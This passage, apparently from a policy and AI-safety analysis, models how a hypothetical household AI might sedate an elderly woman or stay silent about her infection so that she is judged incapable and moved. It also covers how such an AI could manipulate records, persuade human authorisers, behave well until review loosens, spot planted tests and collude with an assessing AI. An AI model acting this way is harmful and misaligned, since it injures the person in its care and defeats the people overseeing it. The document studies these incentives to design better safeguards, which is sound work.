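Guidance published by the Department of Health and Social Care on 15 June gives practical steps for this. Besides warning about sedating medication, it suggests that assessors ask how they know what a person understands and wants, not just whether the person complies. They should review care and medical notes, speak to family and staff, and consider wishes the person expressed earlier, which may take several visits. An investigator could use the same steps to trace the cause of Ruth's confusion, provided that the AI had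 not written all the notes. In a later reply to a parliamentary committee, summarised by Mondaq, the care minister warned practitioners against "superficial or rushed assessments".

Judges in early cases have taken doubt and purpose seriously. Weightmans' *Picking Up The Pieces* (2026) describes a July case about a woman with a learning disability who had told different people different things about where she wanted to live. The judge declined to infer consent from these statements and found that her supported living placement deprived her of her liberty.

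Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI* (2026) covers a case about a 17-year-old with a severe learning disability who needed a caesarean. The hospital planned to sedate her before the operation to keep her calm in unfamiliar surroundings. The judge wrote that the hospital might well have been depriving her of her liberty if it had been sedating her because she strongly objected to the operation.

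These developments concern confinement. The Care Quality Commission's *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* says that the new idea of valid consent does not apply to care and treatment, and that duties under the Mental Capacity Act are unchanged. Asking what caused a person's incapacity would go further, because it would apply the same suspicion of sedatives to the finding of incapacity.

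### A substitute who must follow Ruth's wishes

Another way to remove the gain is to give the AI no authority after a finding of incapacity, whatever the cause. Instead, a substitute decision-maker, perhaps Ruth's daughter, must choose what Ruth would have chosen.

If the substitute chooses the move with probability *q*, the AI's gain from interfering is 3.5*q* − 1, which is positive only when *q* is above about 29%. If the substitute always followed Ruth's refusal, *q* would be zero, because her incapacity would change only who makes the decision. The AI could still impair her, but it would gain nothing by it.

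This rule needs no investigator, and it covers both an infection the AI ignored and a sedative it scheduled. But it depends on how firmly Ruth's wishes bind the substitute. Under the Mental Capacity Act, whoever decides for a person must consider her past and present wishes but act in her best interests. A valid advance refusal of medical treatment is binding, but it cannot determine where she lives. A substitute with this much freedom may be persuaded by the AI's argument that the facility is safer, and *q* could easily exceed 29%. It could also exceed 29% if the substitute sincerely tries to follow Ruth's wishes but wrongly concludes, one time in three, that she would have agreed to go.

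The AI could also try to influence Ruth's daughter instead of Ruth. It might report every fall and none of the good days, or encourage Ruth to name as her substitute a relative who already favours the facility. If it keeps the only record of her wishes, it can choose which remarks the substitute reads. Ruth should therefore record her wishes in her own words with someone independent before anyone doubts her capacity.

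The record should include Ruth's reasons and any conditions. She might want to stay in her house even if she falls, but not if she no longer recognises it. Without such conditions, a substitute could be bound by a wish that she formed in better health and would have changed. Giving the substitute more discretion would help, but it would also raise *q*. If the substitute believes that circumstances have changed too much for the old wish to apply, a court could hear the case.

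### Restoring capacity before anyone overrides

A restoration rule forbids any override of Ruth's decision until she has had help making it, time to recover, treatment for any reversible cause of her incapacity and a new assessment. The Mental Capacity Act already includes parts of this rule, as duties to help people decide and to consider whether they will regain capacity. The restoration rule would be stricter than the Act, because considering whether Ruth may recover next week would not be enough to justify moving her today.

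Let *r* be the chance that this restores capacity the AI has taken away. The gain from interfering is 3.5 × (1 − *r*) − 1, which becomes negative when *r* exceeds about 71%, the same threshold as for tracing. The AI would have little reason to use a sedative that wears off in two days if Ruth's doctors could safely wait a week.

The rule also covers incapacity that an AI exploits, because it does not depend on blame. The doctor who treats Ruth's infection does not need to know whether the AI missed the signs or kept quiet about them. If Ruth recovers, she can refuse again, so the AI has gained nothing by keeping quiet. An inquiry, by contrast, would have to establish what the AI knew about the infection and when.

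Waiting helps less if the AI still controls Ruth's medicines in the meantime. Suppose that nobody may move her unless she fails two assessments a week apart, and that the results are independent. If the AI interferes before both, she fails both 16% of the time, compared with 0.25% if it leaves her alone. That difference is worth about 1.6 points to the AI. Interfering loses it an average of 1.4 points, because it can stop if she passes the first assessment. Its net gain falls from 2.5 points to about 0.2. If a third assessment were required, the AI would lose points overall by interfering before all three.

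In practice, the results would probably not be independent, since a drug that confused Ruth in the first week may well confuse her again in the second. An AI could also wait for her to fail the earlier assessments naturally. Interfering before the last one would then gain it the full 2.5 points. A pharmacist or nurse should therefore take over her medicines from the first finding until the last assessment.

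The most troubling consequence of a restoration rule is that it makes lasting damage more useful to the AI than temporary damage. Waiting lets a sedative wear off but would not undo a serious head injury from a fall. The AI's score counts harm to Ruth, so such an injury would lower it by far more than 1 point. If the injury lowered the score by more than 3.5 points, the AI would not gain by causing it for the sake of a single move. But for authority worth 100 points, that limit rises to 35. A restoration rule should not be the only protection against an AI with so much to gain.

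Delay can hurt Ruth too. If she has progressive dementia, weeks of waiting may expose her to falls without restoring her capacity. The length of the wait should depend on how likely she is to recover and how dangerous her home is in the meantime, and someone other than the AI should estimate both.

### Leaving capacity out of the score

The remaining approach changes what the AI tries to achieve. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use the term "delicate state" for a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, that is hard to define a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. They train an agent to pursue only the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate state.

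In one simulation, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did. By that calculation, pushing gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way.

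For Ruth, the designer would treat capacity as delicate. Let *a* be a medicine schedule the AI is considering, *d* a default schedule, and *C*(*d*) the capacity Ruth would have under the default. The AI chooses the schedule with the highest expected value of:

*U*(*a*, *C*(*d*))

This is the score that schedule *a* would get if Ruth's capacity were what the default would have made it. The effects on her pain and blood pressure still count. If she would lack capacity 5% of the time under the default, every schedule gets the same half a point for the possible move. Sedating her doesn't increase that half point and still lowers the score by 1 point, so the gain from interfering falls from 2.5 to −1. Unlike the other thresholds, this result does not depend on how much the move is worth.

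The calculation needs a baseline because the permission to move Ruth depends on her capacity. The AI cannot leave that value blank, so the designer must supply one that the AI's own choice does not affect. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do so:

- Forecast the state under a trusted default policy. In Ruth's case this could be the schedule a pharmacist would normally recommend.
- Use a general rule for how the state tends to change, such as the usual course of her illness.
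- Keep the state at its present value.

A bad baseline can weaken the protection. If the default schedule already sedates Ruth, the AI will plan as though she were going to be sedated anyway. Using her present capacity as the baseline works while she is well. But once an infection has confused her, the calculation assumes that she will stay confused, so treatment appears to have no effect on the permission.

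An agent with a path-specific objective can also exploit some situations it did not cause. In the ice cream example, the agent will not push anyone, but if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. The researchers consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. In Ruth's home, a well-chosen baseline would keep the AI from delaying the doctor to get its permission. But if she became confused for some other reason, the AI could still propose the move at once, so she would also need the restoration rule.

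Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on simulated recommendation systems that could change their users' tastes. All three baselines slowed the drift in tastes without meaningful loss of accuracy. But tastes drifted somewhat even when a system chose articles at random, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method removes a reason to cause harm, but it is safe only if side effects are unlikely to be harmful. Capacity in old age does not meet that condition well, since an ordinary sleeping pill can impair it without anyone intending it.

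The method also needs a model that can predict Ruth's capacity under a schedule she never followed. Experiments cannot establish such effects over several steps without further assumptions. The researchers could calculate these effects because they had built the simulation.

### Why indifference does not protect her

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010 for agents that might resist being switched off. The agent receives extra reward to make up for what it would lose by shutting down, so it has no reason to seek or avoid shutdown.

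*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies this family of methods to a robot at a concert. The robot is meant to give wristbands to guests who look old enough to drink, and it later earns reward by serving drinks to people who wear them. A human checks only 1% of guests. If the robot maximises its total reward, it gives everyone a wristband and expects 0.99 points per guest. Giving wristbands only to guests who look old enough would earn about 0.50. Like the household AI, the robot gains reward from a condition it can bring about.

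One of their remedies again uses a baseline, rewarding the robot according to whether a guest would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identification. Another adds a corrective reward when the robot changes jobs, which cancels what it would gain at the bar from the extra wristbands it gave out at the door.

In Ruth's case, the designer could give the AI 10 points whenever she keeps her capacity and stays at home. The two outcomes would then be worth the same to the AI, and it would only lose its 1 point by interfering. But the reward has to roughly match what the AI expects from the move. If the reward were 6 points and the AI expected 10, interference would still bring a net gain of 0.4. If the reward were much too high, the AI would have a reason to help Ruth pass an assessment when she lacked capacity.

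Even with the correct payment, small advantages can decide what the AI does. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version of utility indifference in which an agent accepts being switched off because avoiding the switch would slightly lower its utility. If the agent could gain slightly by reusing the switch's parts, it would have a reason to dismantle the switch. If sedating Ruth made her call for help less often at night, the fewer calls might be worth only 0.1 points to the AI, but an AI indifferent to her capacity would have nothing to weigh against that gain. Path-specific objectives would also let the AI choose a heavily sedating painkiller over a milder one for a trivial improvement in pain relief.

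According to *Human Control*, an indifferent agent also has no reason to maintain a switch that matters only during shutdown, or to make sure that the human has the information to give the right instruction. It may also create other agents that do not obey. The household AI might let the assessor's video link fail, or leave the medicine schedule to another program that gains from sedating Ruth.

A refinement called causal indifference requires the agent to prepare for both possible instructions while ignoring its own influence on which one it receives. The agent then has a reason to keep the other program under control, but still has no reason to keep Ruth informed.

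The designer therefore has to add a duty to protect Ruth's capacity. For example, when two treatments work about equally well, the AI might have to choose the one that impairs her less. She could still choose a stronger drug and accept the drowsiness it causes, as long as she decided while she had capacity and someone independent recorded her decision.

### Who looks after Ruth if the AI loses its authority

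Even if the investigator concludes that the AI sedated Ruth, she is still confused and needs someone to decide for her. A rule that cancelled the finding of incapacity would leave her worse off, because her doctors would have to treat a confused refusal as binding. The rule should leave the finding in place and disqualify the AI from deciding for her. The slayer rule works in much the same way, since it bars the killer from inheriting and the estate passes to other heirs.

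Ruth's plan should name a substitute and another care provider in advance. When the AI loses its authority, the substitute takes over her decisions and the other provider takes over her medicines. The AI might continue, under supervision, with harmless tasks such as ordering food if stopping at once would leave her without meals. It should hand over its records immediately, since a new carer who does not know what she has taken could make her condition worse.

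The disqualified AI may still gain if the substitute decides that the facility is best for Ruth. If the substitute decides this in half of the cases of incapacity the AI caused, and those moves still count towards the AI's score, the AI would gain 0.75 points from interfering even if the investigator caught it every time. The AI's score must therefore exclude any move that follows incapacity it caused, whoever makes the decision. The substitute can still choose the facility for Ruth's sake.

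### Using the rules together

The table compares the rules for two kinds of abuse. It assumes that the AI loses 1 point for sedating Ruth and 0.35 points for staying silent about an infection, and that either one raises her chance of incapacity from 5% to 40%.

| Rule | When sedation stops paying | When silence stops paying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inquiry into cause | Tracing succeeds more than 71% of the time | More than 90%, if the inquiry also covers failures to report |
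| Inquiry with a penalty of 10 | More than 36% | More than 45%, on the same condition |
| Substitute decision-maker | The substitute chooses the move less than 29% of the time | Less than 10% |
| Restoration first | Capacity returns more than 71% of the time | More than 90% |
| Path-specific objective | Always, with a sound baseline | Always, with a sound baseline |

No single rule has to meet its threshold alone. Suppose that the investigator traces 40% of the incapacity the AI causes, that restoration works 40% of the time, and that the substitute chooses the move 60% of the time. Each rule would fail to deter sedation by itself. If they fail independently, the AI benefits only when all three do, and its gain is:

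3.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 − 1 = −0.24

It is a strong assumption that tracing and restoration fail independently. If a drug leaves no trace in a blood test, the doctors may also not know they need to reverse it. If tracing and restoration always failed in the same cases, the gain from sedating Ruth would be 3.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 − 1, or 0.26, which is positive again.

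## Whether human sign-off changes the incentive

Many designers would also require a human authoriser to approve the move before the household AI can carry it out. Engineers call this sign-off, or keeping a human in the loop. Sign-off can mean anything from clicking a button to holding a hearing, and these protect Ruth to very different degrees.

### Reading the file, examining Ruth or hearing an advocate

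The lightest form of sign-off is reading a file that the household AI has prepared, with the finding of incapacity, a summary of Ruth's condition and the reasons for the move. A careful authoriser can spot contradictions, such as a report that Ruth cannot describe the facility followed by a quotation in which she describes it. But the AI chose what to include, and if it lists her sedative as a sleep aid, the authoriser has little reason to ask about it.

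An authoriser who examines Ruth in person has a much better chance of catching a false finding. Ruth may explain why she would rather risk a fall than leave, as KK did to Mr Justice Baker. But if the AI has sedated her, the interview will only confirm the finding.

The authoriser can also hear from an advocate, whose job is to argue for Ruth and who therefore has a reason to look for whatever the file leaves out. The advocate can ask her daughter how she was last month, get a list of her medicines from the pharmacist, and question why the assessment was done during such a bad week. This takes time and access, and a confused client cannot tell her advocate where to look. An advocate who gets all their information from the household AI adds little.

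| Form of sign-off | Can it reveal a false finding? | Can it reveal induced or exploited incapacity? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the AI's file | Only if the file contradicts itself | Very rarely |
| Examining Ruth | Often | Only if the authoriser asks about causes and has other sources |
| Hearing an advocate | Often, if the advocate has met Ruth | Yes, if the advocate can get records the AI does not control |

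### Which requests the authoriser refuses

Suppose a human approves 80% of requests, whatever caused the incapacity. In the payoff example with a perfect assessor, the AI's gain from interfering becomes:

0.35 × 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 1.8

The gain was 2.5 without sign-off, so most of the incentive remains when sign-off is required. The 80% figure is not unusually lenient, since second doctors in England leave 79% of treatment plans unchanged and tribunals there refuse discharge in about 90% of the cases they decide.

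More generally, let *a* be the chance that the authoriser approves a request when the AI caused the incapacity. The AI's gain from interfering is 3.5*a* − 1, which is positive when *a* is above about 29%. The approval rate for natural incapacity does not affect this gain, because the AI can make those requests whether or not it interferes.

The overall approval rate is therefore almost no guide to deterrence. Three authorisers could each review the same 100 requests, 20 of which follow incapacity that an AI caused, and each refuse 20. The first refuses at random, so *a* is 80% and interference gains the AI 1.8 points. The second refuses exactly the 20 induced cases, so an AI that interferes loses 1 point and gains nothing. The third refuses 20 cases of natural incapacity because those people plead to stay at home, and approves the induced cases because those people are sedated and too drowsy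 to object. Interference then gains the AI the full 2.5 points, as it would without any review.

To refuse the right cases, the authoriser needs evidence the AI did not select. Suppose a pharmacist's record reveals nine in ten cases of sedation, and the authoriser refuses those but approves 80% of other requests. If the authoriser checks the record for one request in ten, the gain from interfering is still about 1.5 points. It reaches zero only when the authoriser checks more than 71% of requests. Sign-off is then much like the inquiry into cause, except that it happens before Ruth loses her home.

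### How readily people accept automated advice

An authoriser with good evidence may still go along with the AI because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject such advice even when it is sound, can cause the opposite error.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,784 people on what makes reviewers accept wrong suggestions. Participants checked ten figures for carbon dioxide emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong, whether anyone who flagged an error also had to correct it, and whether accurate work earned a bonus. Participants who had to make the corrections were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Bonuses had no consistent effect. Attitudes to AI predicted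 performance better than any demographic factor, and people sceptical of AI caught more errors.

Checking a table is simpler than judging whether a woman can decide where to live, and the participants had little at stake. But the result about extra work probably applies here too, because many organisations require a written justification for a refusal and only a signature for an approval. If refusing Ruth's move means an hour of paperwork and a phone call from the facility, a tired authoriser will find the AI's reasons more convincing. The finding on attitudes suggests that a company could also weaken the check by hiring authorisers who like its product.

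Other evidence is more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 similar members of the public in nine countries. Everyone tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Automation bias was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among the cadets. Algorithm aversion was more common than automation bias in both groups.

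The cadets' training may explain their better results, although the researchers say they cannot prove it. Fewer than half of the cadets they invited took part, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest. Still, people do not defer to machines in every setting, and too little trust can be as dangerous as too much. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down.

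Participants in this experiment also answered once before seeing any advice, which may have kept automation bias low. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research and reports that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. Explaining the AI's advice can increase over-reliance, unless checking the advice is easy compared with doing the task alone. A long, clear explanation of why Ruth should move would be hard to check, so it could make the authoriser less careful.

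Professionals can also rely on AI too much or too little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer. It also reports that judges in Kentucky at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back to their old habits, gradually disregarding the tool's good advice along with the bad.

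A reliable AI makes the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If the household AI has been right about Ruth's medicines, appointments and falls for three years, the authoriser has good grounds to trust it, and may be least alert on the one occasion when it stands to gain from misleading them.

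### An authoriser who hears mainly from the AI

If the authoriser can discuss the request with the household AI, the AI can also argue for it, which gives it a control incentive on the authoriser's beliefs. Raising the approval rate for all requests by 10 percentage points would be worth only 0.05 points to an AI that left Ruth alone, because she would rarely lack capacity. It would be worth 0.4 points to an AI that also sedated her.

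*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, is the best available evidence on how well an AI might argue. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, had three weeks' notice and had done about eight hours of paid research. Even so, they shifted opinion by only 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat, while the AI shifted it by about 13.

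The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. When they also limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Normally it wrote 294 words almost instantly, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can supply.

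This suggests a word limit on submissions to Ruth's authoriser. If the household AI and the advocate may each submit at most 500 words, the AI cannot overwhelm the advocate with details that nobody has time to check. However, the limit removes only part of the AI's advantage. Even the restricted AI matched coached debating champions, and Ruth's advocate is unlikely to be that skilled. The AI's lead was also larger among people who knew less about the issue, and an authoriser who has never met Ruth knows very little about her.

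The participants were members of the public giving opinions on policy. A professional who has to justify a decision about one person should be harder to sway, and would ideally also hear from an advocate. Nobody knows how a shift of 13 points on an opinion scale would translate into approvals. If it raised *a* by the same amount, from 20% to 33%, the AI's expected result from interfering would change from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of about 0.2.

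### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In a 2019 experiment described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, he and Yiling Chen gave participants case files on defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it made the racial disparity in those decisions wider.

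In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people cannot do. The policies also legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can defend a questionable algorithm by pointing to the human who has the last word. When something goes wrong, that human takes the blame. Green would instead require an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and to give the public a chance to review that case before the algorithm is adopted.

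In Ruth's case, the danger is that sign-off replaces a better safeguard. Suppose an investigator traces 80% of the incapacity that household AIs cause, which is enough to make interference unprofitable. The developer then removes the investigator, arguing that none is needed because a human approves every move. If that human approves 80% of requests regardless of what caused the incapacity, the AI's expected result from interfering changes from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 1.8, even though the new arrangement sounds safer.

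One reply is that a human can do more than catch errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that people in such systems can also protect the dignity of those affected, take responsibility and slow the process down. These are good reasons for a person to talk to Ruth before she loses her home. But if the authoriser treats her with respect and then approves the move, the AI still gains just as much.

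Another reply is to accept Green's evidence and ask what would make oversight effective. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue that an overseer needs enough power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control and intentions that fit the role. This is compatible with Green's proposal, since he would let an agency use human oversight if the agency could show that the oversight worked. The two positions differ on what to assume when nobody has tested a particular arrangement. Green's default is safer for an irreversible decision because the experiments on deference give such mixed results.

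### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has written human oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

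- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric features such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Article 26 adds that organisations using high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

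Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and access to public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside safety certification, including many medical devices. A household AI that managed Ruth's medicines might well fall into the second group.

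The article addresses part of Green's criticism, since it mentions automation bias and requires that overseers have the power to refuse. But it requires only that they remain aware of the bias, and awareness may not help much when someone has forty files to read in a morning. For a system like Ruth's, it also does not require anyone to interview the person concerned or obtain records from another source. A developer could probably satisfy most of it with a well-designed screen and a trained employee who sees only the AI's file.

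### Review that loosens in Utah

A pilot in Utah shows how human approval can shrink as an AI handles more cases. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions that its AI issues without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) also reports a weekly sample in the final stage, but HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions.

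This seems reasonable for acne. The AI can choose only from eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient who reacts badly can stop using them. The state's medical licensing board also chooses a physician to oversee the reviews, so the company does not control them entirely. But John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, objects that AI should not practise medicine on its own and doubts it can meet the standards expected of doctors.

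The same schedule would be far riskier for decisions like Ruth's. A hundred cases without a problem is weak evidence about rare faults. If 1% of an AI's requests were faulty, there would be a 37% chance that the first 100 included no faulty ones. Five hundred cases would almost certainly include a faulty one, but if reviewers recognised only a fifth of the faults, there would still be a 37% chance that they noticed none. A household AI could also behave well only until the review loosened.

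A high agreement rate would not show whether sign-off changes the incentive either. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases, and according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, the company must report the agreement rate during the pilot. In another Utah pilot, the agreement rate determines when the review loosens. The Utah Department of Commerce sets the thresholds at more than 98% of 250 requests and then more than 99% of 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first set and nine in the second. A physician who approved everything without reading it would meet both thresholds and end the close review as early as possible.

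If review happens after Ruth has moved, it can deter interference only through a penalty. Suppose the authoriser still approves 80% of requests, reviewers later check one approved move in ten, and they recognise nine in ten of the induced cases they check. The penalty would then have to exceed 71 points, about seven times what the move is worth to the AI. Correcting a decision about acne cream late usually means a new prescription, but for Ruth it might mean trying to get back a house that her family has sold.

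### What a useful sign-off needs

The authoriser should interview Ruth directly, at a time the household AI cannot predict, and write down a provisional view before reading the AI's arguments. A court can do some of this, since judges sometimes meet the person, as KK's did. But a court normally sets hearing dates in advance, so the AI would know when Ruth needed to be alert.

There must also be a record that the AI did not write or select, including the pharmacist's list of her medicines, notes from visitors and an account of her wishes from before the dispute. Courts have an advantage because they can compel people to produce evidence. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the Court of Protection can order a report from a local authority or a health service body. But a judge has to suspect that something is missing before asking for more, and may not if the file looks complete.

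Institutions give up time more easily than any other condition. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe meaningful human control as the ability to make informed choices early enough to influence what a system does. An authoriser with ten minutes per request cannot telephone Ruth's daughter or come back after a change of dose. A court can adjourn for weeks to get a report, but a court process does not guarantee enough time, and the American commitment hearings lasted 3.8 minutes on average.

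Refusing should take no more work than approving, and should not harm the authoriser's career. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns against targets for the number of cases processed, which penalise anyone who stops to investigate. Judges are best placed to refuse because their pay and posts do not depend on pleasing the applicant, while employees of the AI's developer or of the facility are worst placed.

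The AI must also not be able to overturn a refusal just by asking again. Suppose the authoriser approves only 25% of induced cases, which is few enough to deter interference if the AI can ask only once. If it may ask three times and each request is decided independently, it has a 58% chance of at least one approval. Interference would then gain it about 1 point, provided that Ruth stayed confused without further sedation. A court would usually expect new evidence or changed circumstances before reopening the question, and the rule for Ruth should require the same.

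Finally, somebody has to test the authoriser. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for checking AI systems used in drug development, treats human review as a safeguard whose timing, effectiveness and failures need direct evaluation. Testers could send Ruth's authoriser planted requests in which they know that an AI caused the incapacity. Actors could play the patients, as in medical training, and the testers would stop any approved request before it affected anyone. An authoriser who would approve 29% of such requests, roughly the rate at which interference becomes worthwhile, has only about a 3% chance of refusing ten in a row, so ten refusals would be fairly good evidence that the sign-off deters that kind of interference.

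The planted requests must look real to the AI as well as to the authoriser. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. If the household AI recognised a planted case, it might write a franker file than usual, which would make the authoriser look more perceptive than they are.

Courts have no comparable test, since nobody sends judges invented applications to see how many they approve. Judges give reasons, and a higher court can correct a judge who misread the evidence or applied the wrong standard. But an appeal court normally works from the evidence the first judge heard, so if Ruth's sedation never came up in the first hearing, it is unlikely to come up on appeal.

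## Collusion between the assessing and the acting system

The payoff examples so far assume that the assessor reports what it believes, even when that belief is wrong. Suppose instead that it interviews Ruth and finds that she has weighed the danger of a fall, but the household AI needs a finding that she cannot weigh it, so the assessor reports that. Or suppose it learns from the pharmacist that the household AI has been sedating her, and leaves this out of its report. Both are cases of collusion, meaning that the assessor and the actor coordinate in a way that serves their own goals and defeats the purpose of the check. Ruth is then no better protected than if one system did both jobs.

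### Payments, favours and shared goals

In the most familiar kind of collusion, the actor gives the assessor something in exchange for a helpful report. Rules on financial ties between human assessors mainly guard against this. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes paying a supervisor to misreport findings from paying the supervisor not to investigate. An assessor that never asked for Ruth's pharmacy records could truthfully say it knew of no sedative, so a deal not to look would leave no false statement to discover. The paper shows that an organisation can ignore such deals if supervision is likely to produce information at a low cost. This is a reason to send the assessor the pharmacy records automatically.

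Collusion can also be tacit. The assessor learns that agreeable reports bring more work, and the household AI's developer learns which assessor is agreeable, without either making an offer. Two systems with the same goal don't need to exchange favours. If a developer scores both on Ruth's welfare, the assessor gains directly from the move, so it has its own reason to help the household AI.

Correlated errors can produce the same verdicts as collusion. The professionals who assessed KK, for example, could each have leaned towards safety independently. One way to distinguish them is to imagine that the assessor no longer benefits from the move at all. A colluding assessor would then report truthfully, while a mistaken one would repeat the mistake.

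### What silence is worth

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, published as a journal article in 1986), by the economist Jean Tirole, gives the standard account of bought silence. It describes an organisation with three levels. An agent does the work, a principal wants to know how well it is done but cannot watch, and a supervisor watches on the principal's behalf. In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, and a production engineer checks a sample and reports how many are faulty.

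If the principal can see every payment, a fixed salary keeps the engineer honest, because a false report gains the engineer nothing. The principal can then reduce the worker's pay when the engineer reports many faults. This arrangement fails if the worker can secretly pay the engineer, because each fault the engineer leaves out saves the worker money that the two can share. The fixed salary doesn't prevent this, since the engineer receives it whether or not the report is accurate.

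In the most extreme version, the principal sees only that the parts have arrived, and the supervisor becomes useless. Tirole points out that this is not the general case. If the principal later sees something related to the true quality of the parts, the supervisor's pay can depend on it. For Ruth, that later evidence could be a new assessment after a pharmacist has taken over her medicines.

Tirole expects that most hidden payments are not money. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in France's state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers and that it was very hard to get information from them about their workshops.

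In Ruth's case, the household AI is the agent, the assessor is the supervisor, and the principal is whoever set up the check. The assessor will hide what it knows if the AI can offer it more for staying silent than the principal offers for a truthful report. Suppose the assessor has the pharmacist's record of the sedative, and reporting it would stop the move. The move is worth *G* = 10 points to the AI, so the AI would give up at most 10 points to keep the record hidden. Part of any secret transfer is lost, because the parties have to disguise it and no court will enforce the deal. If half is lost, at most 5 points reach the assessor, so a truthful report must be worth at least 5 points to the assessor.

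More generally, if a share *λ* of each side payment disappears, the reward for the truth must be at least:

(1 − *λ*) × *G*

If nine tenths disappeared, a reward of 1 point would be enough. If half disappeared but a finding gave the AI authority over all of Ruth's affairs, worth 100 points, the reward would have to be 50 points.

Tirole's 1992 model treats the loss as fixed for simplicity. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) derives the loss from the supervisor's risk aversion in the 1986 model and finds that it depends on the stakes. Even if a designer had measured a loss of one half for a single move, they could not assume the same loss for a much broader authority.

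Rewarding reports could also lead to wrongful blocks. An assessor that earned 5 points for every move it blocked would have a reason to block moves that should go ahead. The reward works better if it requires evidence that somebody else can check, such as the pharmacist's record. But nobody can directly verify a judgement that Ruth cannot weigh a risk. Economists call this kind of information soft.

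*Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) shows that soft information can remain useful even when supervisor and agent collude, as long as one of them knows something the other does not. This private knowledge makes a secret deal harder to strike. An assessor that did not know what the move was worth to the household AI might ask for too much and get nothing. The two systems would not face this obstacle if they could read each other's records.

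### Favours over many cases

Tirole argues that long relationships help people keep to secret deals, because doing a favour is less risky when the other person will have a chance to return it. He sees this as one reason why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts.

Suppose an assessor earns 1 point per assessment and, if it is agreeable, has a 90% chance of getting another case after each one. It can then expect nine more cases. If one honest report would end the relationship, the assessor would lose 9 expected points by being honest. A 5-point reward for honesty would be too small to offset that loss, even though nobody has offered a bribe. If the chance of another case were only 10%, the assessor would lose about 0.1 points.

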